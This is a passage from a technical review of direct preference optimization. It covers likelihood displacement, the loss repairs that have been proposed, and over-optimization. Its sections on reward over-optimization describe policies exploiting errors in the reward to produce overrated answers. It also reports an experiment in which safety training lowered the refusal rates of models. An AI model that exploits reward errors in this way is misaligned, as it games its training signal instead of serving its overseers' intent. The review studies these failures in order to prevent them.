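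### Shared words and similar meanings

Suppose two answers differ in one word and continue identically. DPO pushes up the probability of each later token in the preferred answer and pushes down the probability of the same token in the rejected one. If the model gives the token a probability of 0.9 after the preferred word and 0.8 after the rejected one, the upward push on the token's score is 0.1 and the downward push is 0.2. To the extent that the network treats the two contexts alike, the token becomes less likely in both. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this under the assumption that the model assigns higher probabilities to the shared tokens in the preferred answer. The preferred word becomes more likely, but the shared tokens after it become less likely, so a long shared ending can lower the probability of the whole preferred answer.

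In one experiment, GPT-2 small was trained to label the sentiment of tweets. When the answers were only "Positive" and "Negative", training made the preferred answer more likely. When both answers ended in "sentiment", the preferred one became less likely, and its likelihood fell further with the longer ending "sentiment based on my judgement".

But even a one-word preferred answer can become less likely. Razin and colleagues trained three models with DPO on one prompt at a time, after first training them on the preferred tokens. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was one token. The table shows the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

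| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | variants of "yes" |
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" with a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | variants of "yes" |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

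Yuan and colleagues also prove that a one-token preferred answer must become more likely, but their proof assumes that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden state, the internal vector from which the model predicts the next token, fixed. Razin and colleagues explain that the preferred answer can become less likely because training changes the hidden state too. A token's score is the dot product of the hidden state and that token's output vector, and DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

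In a one-dimensional example, the output vectors are 1 for "Yes", −1 for "No" and −1.5 for "Never". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the hidden state by $-1 - (-1.5) = 0.5$. The score of "No" falls by 0.5 and that of "Never" by 0.75, so "No" becomes more likely relative to "Never", as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5, because "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning and the difference between their vectors points toward "Yes".

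For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score, CHES. With $H_w$ and $H_l$ as the sums of the hidden states along the two answers, it is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This score has the same form as the gradient condition above, with hidden states in place of gradients. It was computed for every pair in UltraFeedback, and a separate model was then trained on each of several groups of 512 pairs, chosen at five levels of similarity. The preferred answers' log-probability rose in the groups with low scores and fell further as scores increased in the others. The number of edits between the two answers, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, didn't predict displacement. Pairs with high scores often had a longer rejected answer, because a longer answer adds more hidden states to the sum.

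### A model trained to refuse that refused less

Razin and colleagues then used DPO to make Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions, refuse unsafe requests more often. Each model wrote two answers to each of the unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench. A judge model labeled which answers were refusals, and a refusal was always preferred to a compliant answer. If both answers refused or both complied, a reward model picked the preferred one.

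On the training requests, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on unseen requests fell by similar amounts. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so training lowered the probability of one refusal in favor of a very similar one, as with "No" and "Never". Training only on pairs of refusals or only on pairs of compliant answers also lowered refusal rates.

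Training on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised the refusal rate above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more pairs the rate fell again. Most of the selected pairs had one refusal and one compliant answer. A developer could probably get much of the benefit by selecting such pairs directly, since the judge had already labeled them.

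### The three properties in *3D-Properties*

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024) describe a sequence in which the rejected answer's probability drops drastically, DPO then degrades into suppressing rejected answers without steering the preferred ones, and probability spreads to answers outside the data. In their toy model, a small network with four prompts and ten possible answers, the probability of preferred answers rose and then fell, while that of unseen answers rose.

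Yan and colleagues explain this by differentiating the loss with respect to the two probabilities. The ratio of the rejected answer's derivative to the preferred one's is $-\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$, whose size grows without limit as the rejected answer becomes unlikely. The push on the network's weights need not grow with it. Since $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi / \pi$, the large derivative multiplies an equally small change in probability. With respect to log-probabilities, the two derivatives are always equal in size and shrink as the margin grows. They also contrast DPO with reward models, whose two derivatives are equal in size, but this contrast disappears when DPO's derivatives are taken with respect to log-probabilities. Yuan and colleagues identified the asymmetry that remains, which is between the lengths of the two log-probability gradients.

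Their experiments with Baichuan2 models on math problems tested whether the source of the answers matters. The last two columns show the percentage of test solutions that GPT-4 gave full marks.

| Preferred answers from | Rejected answers from | 13B | 33B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO training | – | 32.2 | 44.5 |
| The model itself | The model itself | 37.1 | 47.5 |
| Reference solutions | The model itself | 32.9 | 44.2 |
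| The model itself | Qwen1.5 7B | 28.3 | 44.5 |
| Reference solutions | Qwen1.5 7B | 26.8 | 46.6 |

Training worked best when the model itself wrote both the preferred and rejected answers, and in those runs the log-probability of the rejected answers also fell most slowly. Rejected answers from Qwen harmed the smaller model most. This fits the gradient argument, because another model's text starts out unlikely and so produces a large gradient. But that text also has a recognizable style, which can reveal which answer was rejected. The larger model doesn't follow the pattern, since it improved when both answers came from other sources.

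### What the loss leaves undetermined

These explanations concern the path of training. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, argue that the fault lies in the loss itself. The DPO loss for one labeled pair splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\log \sigma(\beta h) = -\tfrac12\,\beta h \;+\; \Big[-\tfrac12 \log \sigma(\beta h) - \tfrac12 \log \sigma(-\beta h)\Big]$$

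The first part uses the label and, on its own, would raise the preferred answer's probability and lower the rejected one's with constant force. The part in brackets doesn't depend on which answer won. It is lowest at $h = 0$ and acts as a regularizer that keeps the policy near the reference model.

If the regularizer is applied to all possible pairs of answers, it is lowest only when every answer has the same policy-to-reference ratio, which means that the policy equals the reference model. In practice, DPO applies it only to the recorded pairs, where it restrains the difference between the two answers' log-ratios but lets both rise or fall together. Guo and colleagues call this *likelihood underdetermination*. The regularizer needs no labels, so a developer can also apply it to answers that nobody has compared.

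Proximalized preference optimization (PRO) treats all the unseen answers as a single "hyper response". Its probability is one minus the total probability of the labeled answers, so it takes almost no computation. In the version for pairs, PRO amounts to DPO with extra labels that mark every labeled answer as tied with the hyper response.

In the opening example, with $\beta = 1$ and half of the sampling weight on the hyper response, the optimum assigns probability 0.32 to the preferred answer, 0.11 to the rejected one and 0.57 to all the others combined. Guo and colleagues prove that at any optimum, all unseen answers have the same ratio of policy probability to reference probability, while favored answers have a higher ratio and disfavored answers a lower one. With a single pair, the preferred answer therefore has the highest ratio. Since the ratios average to one under the reference model,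 the preferred answer's ratio must exceed one, so it gains probability.

The result applies only if an optimum exists. When the labels always agree, the first part of the loss can outweigh the regularizer, as it does in DPO, leaving no optimum. Guo and colleagues prove that an optimum exists if the regularizer's coefficient $\alpha$ exceeds a threshold. When they trained Pythia 6.9B on dialogue data with 99% of the preferred answers removed, the win rate was 5.6% at $\alpha = 2.5$ and 57.2% at $\alpha = 17.5$.

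For text, the hyper response contains almost everything the model might write, and its probability is close to one under both models. PRO then keeps each labeled answer's probability near its reference value, which prevents displacement. But it doesn't control how probability moves among unseen answers.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) reach a similar diagnosis in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*. They prove that the DPO loss also follows from an objective whose KL penalty covers only the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those inside it, the optimum of that objective gives every answer in the dataset at most $1/e$, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This limit comes from the function that defines the KL penalty, $t \log t$, where $t$ is the ratio of an answer's new probability to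 its reference probability. The function is lowest at $t = 1/e$.

### How the repairs compare

Most repairs to the loss push the preferred answer harder than the rejected one. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, work out how much harder. Let $R$ be the weight on the preferred answer's gradient divided by the weight on the rejected one's, $\rho$ the cosine of the angle between the gradients, and $L = \|g_l\|/\|g_w\|$. If $\rho$ is positive, the preferred answer holds or gains probability while the rejected one holds or loses it exactly when

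$$\rho L \;\le\; R \;\le\; L/\rho$$

In the earlier example, $L$ is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.6, so $R$ has to be between 1.2 and 3.3 for the preferred answer to become more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Both become more likely if $R$ is above this range and less likely if it is below. DPO always has $R = 1$, so it makes both answers less likely in this example.

**Adding a likelihood term.** *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* adds $-\frac{\alpha}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$ to the loss, where $|y_w|$ is the preferred answer's length in tokens. This term is the ordinary supervised loss on the preferred answer, and adding it stopped preferred answers from becoming less likely on GSM8K.

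**DPO-Positive**, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, penalizes the preferred answer only when it falls below its reference probability:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta h_\theta - \lambda \max\!\Big(0,\; \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\Big)\right)$$

This penalizes displacement but doesn't rule it out. With $\beta = \lambda = 1$, lowering the preferred answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.10 and the rejected answer's from 0.20 to 0.01 still reduces the loss from 0.69 to 0.18.

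**Reward calibration**, Chen and colleagues' own method, estimates the lengths of the two gradients during training and sets $R$ to $L$, the midpoint of the range on a logarithmic scale.

The table gives $R$ for a 100-token preferred answer at $\beta = 0.1$, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$.

| Loss | $R$ at DPO's starting weight of 0.5 | $R$ when the weight has dropped to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
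| DPO | 1 | 1 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 1.2 | 11 |
| DPO-Positive, preferred answer below reference | 2 | 2 |
| DPO-Positive, preferred answer above reference | 1 | 1 |
| Reward calibration | 2 | 2 |

The likelihood term doesn't weaken as the model learns the preference, so late in training it can raise the probability of the rejected answer along with that of the preferred one. It also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer even if that answer is poor. This would be a drawback for data like that of Geng and colleagues, where DPO improved a model but imitating the preferred answers made it worse.

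When Yuan and colleagues trained models on summaries of forum posts, the likelihood term and DPO-Positive each raised the preferred answers' log-probability, while plain DPO lowered it. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) still uses the likelihood term and reports better results than plain DPO. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering by similarity led to more refusals than the term did.

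But filtering discards most of the data. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs. Its method, MixDPO, trains on the pairs in a planned order. With Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, it did better than DPO-Positive and the likelihood term. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, also keep such pairs, but use them to test whether small changes to the weights make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely.

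Guo and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on UltraFeedback with PRO and with DPO, then compared each method's best results over five values of $\beta$. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 20.2% with PRO and 18.4% with DPO. PRO scored 29.0% on the instruction-following test IFEval, and DPO scored 19.2%. DPO was half a point ahead on ARC, a set of science questions.

The largest reported gain comes from reward calibration, which raised the average of Mistral 7B after DPO from 24.3 to 36.4 on six benchmarks. This gain is probably weak evidence about displacement. Without calibration, the DPO model solved 37.6% of GSM8K problems, yet its scores on three of the benchmarks were identical to those of another model that solved none. A failed evaluation would explain this better than a gradual loss of probability. Calibration raised Mistral's GSM8K score by 0.6 points and the six-benchmark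 average of Qwen 2.5 7B by 0.5.

### When the fall is harmless

A preferred answer only has to be better than the answer it was compared with. If both are worse than what the model usually writes, both should become less likely. The RLHF optimum also lowers the probability of every answer whose reward is below $\beta \log Z$. Displacement is also harmless when probability moves to another wording of the same answer, such as from "Yes" to "yes".

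Keeping the probability of preferred answers from falling doesn't always improve a model. SquaredPO, a loss from Pipano and colleagues, replaces the KL penalty with one that is lowest when an answer keeps its reference probability. They trained Llama 3 8B on summaries, and after one epoch the probability of preferred answers had fallen less with SquaredPO than with DPO. But the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were nearly the same, at 29.2% and 29.6%. *AIPO* (2024) also reports a variant of DPO that improved performance while the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected answers fell.

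Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, compared likelihood with quality in models of 7 and 35 billion parameters. Models that gave the preferred answers a higher likelihood tended to remember facts better, but they didn't consistently win more comparisons. Slightly lower likelihood was associated with more varied output and better results on new prompts. Shi and colleagues suggest monitoring the ten most likely next tokens instead. It is a warning sign when their combined probability shrinks, or when the spread of probability among them starts to narrow after widening.

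*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) reports early experiments in which the probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers fell and the model's text degenerated. Adding a term that rewarded a higher likelihood for the preferred answer made training much more stable.

### Which departures make it worse

*Hard labels* remove the point at which the preferred answer's probability would stop falling. In the gradient example, its log-probability falls by 0.077 for each unit of $h$. If 75% of raters agree and $\beta$ is 0.1, training stops at $h = 11$, where the preferred answer has 43% of its reference probability, assuming that the gradients keep their lengths and angle. With unanimous labels, there is no such stopping point. In Pipano and colleagues' DPO runs, 99.6% of the preferred answers that became less likely in the first epoch kept falling in each of the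 next three, compared with 4.2% with SquaredPO. IPO's finite target limits the fall in principle, but Razin and colleagues also observed displacement with IPO.

*Near-identical pairs* are the best-supported cause, based on the refusal experiment and the CHES tests. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) proves an extreme case for a model that ignores word order. If the model learns to prefer "a very good film" to "a very bad film", both become less likely and "good good good good" becomes more likely, because "good" is the only word that distinguishes the preferred text.

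Rejected answers that are already very unlikely are another risk. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) traces instability in vision-language models to these easy cases, where DPO reduces the weight on the example, but often not enough to offset the rejected answer's large gradient.

The evidence on *dropping the reference model* is mixed. The reference model affects only a pair's weight, not the directions of the two gradients, so removing it doesn't create entanglement. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports that the reference model stabilizes training but also finds, as Yang, Zhang and colleagues did, that training can stall on pairs for which it favors the rejected answer. When Yuan and colleagues trained with SimPO, which uses no reference model, the average log-probabilities of both answers fell. But in Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5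 7B averaged 45.5 on benchmarks with SimPO and 44.8 with DPO. SimPO's length averaging may help, because it makes $R$ equal to the rejected answer's length divided by the preferred one's. This strengthens the push on the preferred answer when the rejected one is longer, as it often is in the pairs that CHES flags.

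## What happens when training pushes beyond the data

DPO's equivalence with RLHF depends on *coverage*, the extent to which the training pairs include the answers that the trained policy will produce. Gaps in coverage usually do little harm while the policy is still close to the reference model. With further training, answer quality often falls even as the DPO loss keeps improving, which is called *over-optimization*.

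### Two policies with the same loss

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three answers, A, B and C, all equally likely under the reference model. Two raters compare A with B and disagree. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B and never gives C has the lowest possible DPO loss, $\log 2$ per label, and so does a policy that gives C almost every time.

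A KL penalty would distinguish them, because their divergences from the reference model are 0.41 and 1.10. If all three answers had the same reward, RLHF would stay at the reference model. But RLHF also needs a reward for C, which nobody has compared with anything. If the reward model overrates C by one point and $\beta$ is 0.1, the RLHF policy multiplies the odds of C by 22,000 and also gives C almost every time. RLHF therefore needs coverage too, but it fails because the reward model's estimate for C is wrong.

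Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure how well the data cover a policy with a coverage coefficient. For pairs sampled from the reference model, it is

$$C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The reference model has a coefficient of 1. A policy that always gives the same answer has a coefficient of 2 if the reference model gives that answer half the time, and 1,000 if it gives it one time in a thousand. Known guarantees for DPO depend on the largest coefficient of any policy the network can express. A policy that always gives one particular 100-token answer can easily have a coefficient of $10^{30}$, so these guarantees are too weak to be useful for open-ended text. DPO may still work there, but the theory doesn't explain why.

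### Quality rises, then falls

Rafailov and colleagues trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize forum posts. They used the losses of DPO, IPO and SLiC-HF, each with seven values of $\beta$. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. With all three losses, the win rate first rose and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. When $\beta$ was small, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models performed best after a quarter of the first pass through the data.

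The results fit a formula that Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found for RLHF in 2023. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in quality is

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The gain peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and is back to zero at $d = e^{a/b}$, so a policy loses its whole gain once its divergence is $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times that at the peak. This factor shouldn't be taken too literally, since a quadratic curve in $d$ fits the data about as well. The constants must also depend on the number of comparisons, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out, so the best KL divergence for one dataset may not suit a larger one.

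It is unclear whether the choice of loss changes this pattern or only how quickly it appears. IPO over-optimized less than DPO and reached a lower KL divergence at the same $\beta$, which is expected because its squared loss restrains the margin more strongly than DPO's logistic loss does. The 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimization with IPO, but it may not have moved far enough from the reference model for quality to fall. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the rise and fall as common to direct methods, whatever the variant. Its method, which adapts the KL penalty during training, reached a higher peak than DPO.

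The losses probably share this pattern because none of them directly limits answers outside the recorded pairs.

### Fresh samples and a fixed dataset

A developer can improve coverage by sampling new answers from the current policy during training. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) tested how much this helps. They compared offline training on a fixed dataset with online training on pairs sampled from the current policy, which were labeled by a preference model trained on the same dataset. Both used the IPO loss, so that only the source of the answers differed. An 11-billion-parameter model was used in place of human raters, both to label the original data and to judge the results.

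Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets and was generally better at equal KL divergence. It did so even though the comparison favored offline training, whose results came from pooled runs with many settings, while online training used a single setting. Quality eventually fell with both methods. The labels for the new answers came from a preference model that had not been trained on such answers, and its accuracy dropped as the policy moved away from the original data.

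Tang and colleagues then tested five possible explanations for the gap:

- *Coverage.* They saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the pairs and used them for offline training. This closed little of the gap, except on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.
- *Quality of the answers.* Offline training on pairs written by the final online policy, which was much better than the starting model, improved the starting model only slightly.
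- *Accuracy as a classifier.* Offline policies ordered the dataset's pairs correctly more often than online policies did, yet wrote worse answers.
- *The contrast between two answers.* With supervised training on the preferred answer alone, the gap remained on most datasets. In this case, however, the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so coverage could explain the gap.
- *Model size.* Moving from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap but did not close it.

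The result for the shuffled pairs is the most informative, because the same pairs in their original order reproduce the online run exactly. Coverage theory can't account for the difference, since it describes the exact minimum of the loss, and the order of the pairs could not matter if training reached that minimum. Training seems to work better when the policy trains on pairs it might have generated itself at that point. A small amount of shuffling did no harm, which fits this explanation.

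Offline training worked better when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. A larger quality gap between the answers didn't help if both were far from what that model would write. Yan and colleagues also got better results on math problems with the model's own answers, at least for their smaller model.

### Implicit rewards away from the training pairs

DPO's implicit reward is also less accurate than a separate model trained on the same comparisons. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, preference models classified 70% to 90% of their training pairs correctly, while offline policies of the same size peaked at about 70%. The preference models were also clearly more accurate on answers from the online run, which neither had trained on. But the preference models took both answers as input together, while a policy scores each one separately, and Tang and colleagues note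 that a reward model that also scores answers separately would make a fairer comparison.

A more accurate implicit reward doesn't guarantee better answers. Rafailov and colleagues found almost no relationship between the reward's accuracy and the win rate for DPO and SLiC-HF. They found a weak relationship for IPO, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The training loss didn't predict the win rate either. Tang and colleagues tested how well policies ranked pairs of their own answers, and even the online policies did no better than chance.

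Length is a simple example of how generalization goes wrong. If preferred summaries tend to be slightly longer, a reward that rises steadily with length fits the pairs, but it also favors summaries longer than any in the data. Rafailov and colleagues had models answer new prompts, then measured how much of the variation in the log policy-to-reference ratio could be explained by length alone. Length explained more of the variation in the smallest model than in the larger ones, and more in models constrained to stay close to the reference model. The researchers suggest that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features.

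Park and colleagues (2024) found that answers kept getting longer during DPO training even after their quality had stopped improving. When Rafailov and colleagues tested a penalty on length, it changed the trade-off between quality and KL divergence, but quality still rose and then fell as divergence grew. At low divergence, the model with the penalty did worse than the one without it.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

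Huang and colleagues argue that the KL penalty itself is too weak. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds the probability ratio to its logarithm:

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\phi(z_w) - \phi(z_l)\big]\Big), \qquad \phi(z) = z + \log z, \qquad z = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

DPO uses $\log z$ alone. The extra $z$ comes from adding the chi-squared divergence, which equals $(C(\pi) - 1)/2$, to the RLHF objective as a second penalty. The constant that depends only on the prompt cancels as before. The published loss also clips very large differences.

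The change matters most for answers with a high estimated reward. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward model rates a rare answer one point above all others. Under the KL penalty, the policy can increase this answer's probability relative to the others by a factor of 22,000. With χPO, the factor is about 9, because it grows roughly in proportion to the reward rather than exponentially.

The chi-squared divergence is a suitable penalty because it limits how much reward errors can grow. If $\varepsilon$ is the typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimated reward on the reference model's answers, then

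$$\text{average error on the answers of } \pi \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\sqrt{C(\pi)}$$

The KL divergence can be small even when this danger is large. If a policy gives one answer 10% of the time and the reference model gives it once in a million times, the KL divergence is only 1.06, but the coverage coefficient is 10,000, so the average error can be 100 times $\varepsilon$. The chi-squared penalty grows in proportion to $C(\pi)$, while the possible error grows only with the square root of $C(\pi)$, so a policy gains little by exploiting errors on rare answers.

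Huang and colleagues prove that, with a well-chosen $\beta$ and $n$ pairs, χPO's average reward falls short of that of any comparison policy $\pi^*$ by at most order $\sqrt{C(\pi^*)/n}$. The bound depends on how well the data cover $\pi^*$, not on the worst-covered policy the network could express. With enough pairs, χPO therefore does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the data cover well.

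They illustrate the difference with an example in which the reference model gives a safe answer worth 0.5 half of the time. Two rare answers, each with a probability of 0.05%, are worth 1 and 0, and all other answers are worth 0. In a dataset of 1,000 pairs, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears. The fit may then assign the high reward to the worthless rare answer. The table shows what each method does with this mistaken reward.

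| Policy | Safe answer | Overrated answer | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.05% | 0.25 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 4% | 96% | 0.02 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 87% | 13% | 0.43 |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.05$ | 99% | 0.5% | 0.50 |
| χPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 96% | 0.3% | 0.48 |

A stronger KL penalty fixes most of the problem here, but Huang and colleagues construct a more elaborate example in which DPO fails for every value of $\beta$.

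For language models, the guarantee is weaker than it looks. It assumes that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, that the network can express the optimal policy and that the pairs come from the reference model. It also assumes that implicit reward differences are bounded across all possible answers, but clipping acts only on the recorded pairs. In the opening example with A, B and C, the χPO loss is also $\log 2$ for every policy that makes A and B equally likely, so the loss alone doesn't determine how likely C is. And when both answers in a pair become less likely, as often happens in DPO training, $z$ is below 1 for both and χPO behaves much like DPO. For example, if the two values of $z$ are 0.5 and 0.05, their logarithms differ by 2.30 and the new term adds only 0.45 to that difference.

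Theoretical work has since extended χPO, for example to corrupted or private labels in *SquareχPO* (2025). Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) tested χPO on UltraFeedback in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*. The answers in UltraFeedback come from many other models, so χPO's guarantee doesn't apply. Their own method, PEPO, splits the data into parts and trains a small add-on to the model on each part. To generate text, it gives each token the lowest probability it has under any of the resulting models, then renormalizes. An answer is therefore likely only if it is likely under all the models.

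The table shows how often each method's answers beat the starting model's on AlpacaEval 2, at the best point in training.

| Model | DPO with supervised term | χPO | PEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 69.7% | 70.7% | 76.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 72.4% | 82.8% | 87.2% |

χPO was clearly better than DPO with a supervised term on Mistral but not on Llama. PEPO did best on both, and its win rate leveled off during training, while plain DPO's rose for a few epochs and then dropped sharply. PEPO's own proof doesn't cover this experiment either. For 100-token answers, it would need more than 7,500 models, and Barla and colleagues used between two and four.

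### Better pairs and earlier stopping

Sampling fresh answers improves coverage directly but requires a labeler throughout training. If human labels are the main cost, a developer can instead choose more carefully which pairs to label. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) proposes generating many answers per prompt and labeling only the most informative pairs. Under Bradley-Terry, the information in a label is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance that the first answer wins. Labeling an evenly matched pair gives about 25 times as much information as labeling a pair where $p$ is 99%, if the answers in the two pairs differ equally in other respects.

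Han and colleagues also consider which differences between answers affect the final policy. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the DPO policy falls short of the RLHF optimum, and both bounds depend on the choice of pairs through the same matrix. Their selection rule needed fewer labels than common alternatives on film reviews and dialogue. However, all the candidates come from the reference model before training starts, so the method makes better use of labels in the region that model covers without extending it.

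Choosing among existing pairs can also help. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used a reward model to score the pairs in several open DPO datasets, then combined selected pairs into a smaller mixture. Models trained on this mixture were better than those trained on larger individual datasets.

The simplest measure is to stop training early, but the loss on held-out pairs is a poor guide to when. In Barla and colleagues' DPO runs, the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss did not give the best answers. Their timings suggest that developers could monitor the quality of answers during training instead, although they conclude that this isn't possible and that early stopping is therefore not an option. Generating and judging a full set of test answers took about half an hour for an 8-billion-parameter model, while one epoch of DPO training took 3.6 hours. A developer could therefore test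 the model several times per epoch, although the judge's biases would then influence which checkpoint is chosen.

### Evidence in favor of offline training

Offline training can match or beat reinforcement learning. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), DPO improved the language model Alpaca-7B more than PPO did, and adding a supervised loss helped further. The paper attributes this to DPO having no separate reward model for the policy to exploit. But the same paper lists overfitting and a bias toward answers outside the data among DPO's weaknesses, so DPO isn't necessarily safe from over-optimization. The result shows that a simple offline method can beat badly controlled reinforcement learning. Zhao and colleagues found that SLiC-HF, another offline method, did about as well as a larger RLHF model once they corrected for length.

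*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) offers a theoretical reason why simple methods work so well. The usual guarantees concern the error in recovering the whole optimal policy, which shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ with $n$ comparisons. Kang asks only whether the fitted reward ranks the best answer first. If the best answer has a reward of 1 and the next best 0.5, the best answer stays first as long as each estimated reward is off by less than 0.25, and larger errors quickly become rare as data accumulate. Kang proves that the expected loss from choosing the wrong answer falls exponentially with $n$.

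The theorem requires that the comparisons come from the reference model, that the model can fit the true reward, and that the best answer's reward always exceeds the others by some minimum amount. The last condition is hard to meet for open-ended text, where the best answer usually has many equally good paraphrases. The theorem also concerns the answer with the highest reward, which isn't necessarily the one the policy gives most often, because the policy's probabilities depend on the reference model too. It therefore best explains why a fitted reward is good at choosing from a list of candidates. It doesn't contradict the evidence of over-optimization, which concerns the answers a policy generates after training on limited data.

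### One stage among several

For the open model Olmo 3, developers handle these limits by placing DPO between supervised training and reinforcement learning. Training also included DPO for SmolLM 3, Nemotron 3, LLaDA2.0 and Instella-MoE, which are other open models from 2025 and 2026.

In a pipeline like Olmo 3's, DPO is followed by reinforcement learning, which trains on the policy's own answers and so provides the fresh samples that a fixed dataset lacks. The best DPO checkpoint is then the one that leads to the best model after reinforcement learning, which isn't necessarily the one that scores highest before it. For example, limiting the length difference within Olmo 3's chat pairs lowered math scores after DPO but led to a better final model. χPO can also be used before reinforcement learning, because it produces an ordinary model that can be trained further. PEPO produces a combination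 of several models, so Barla and colleagues recommend it only as the last step.
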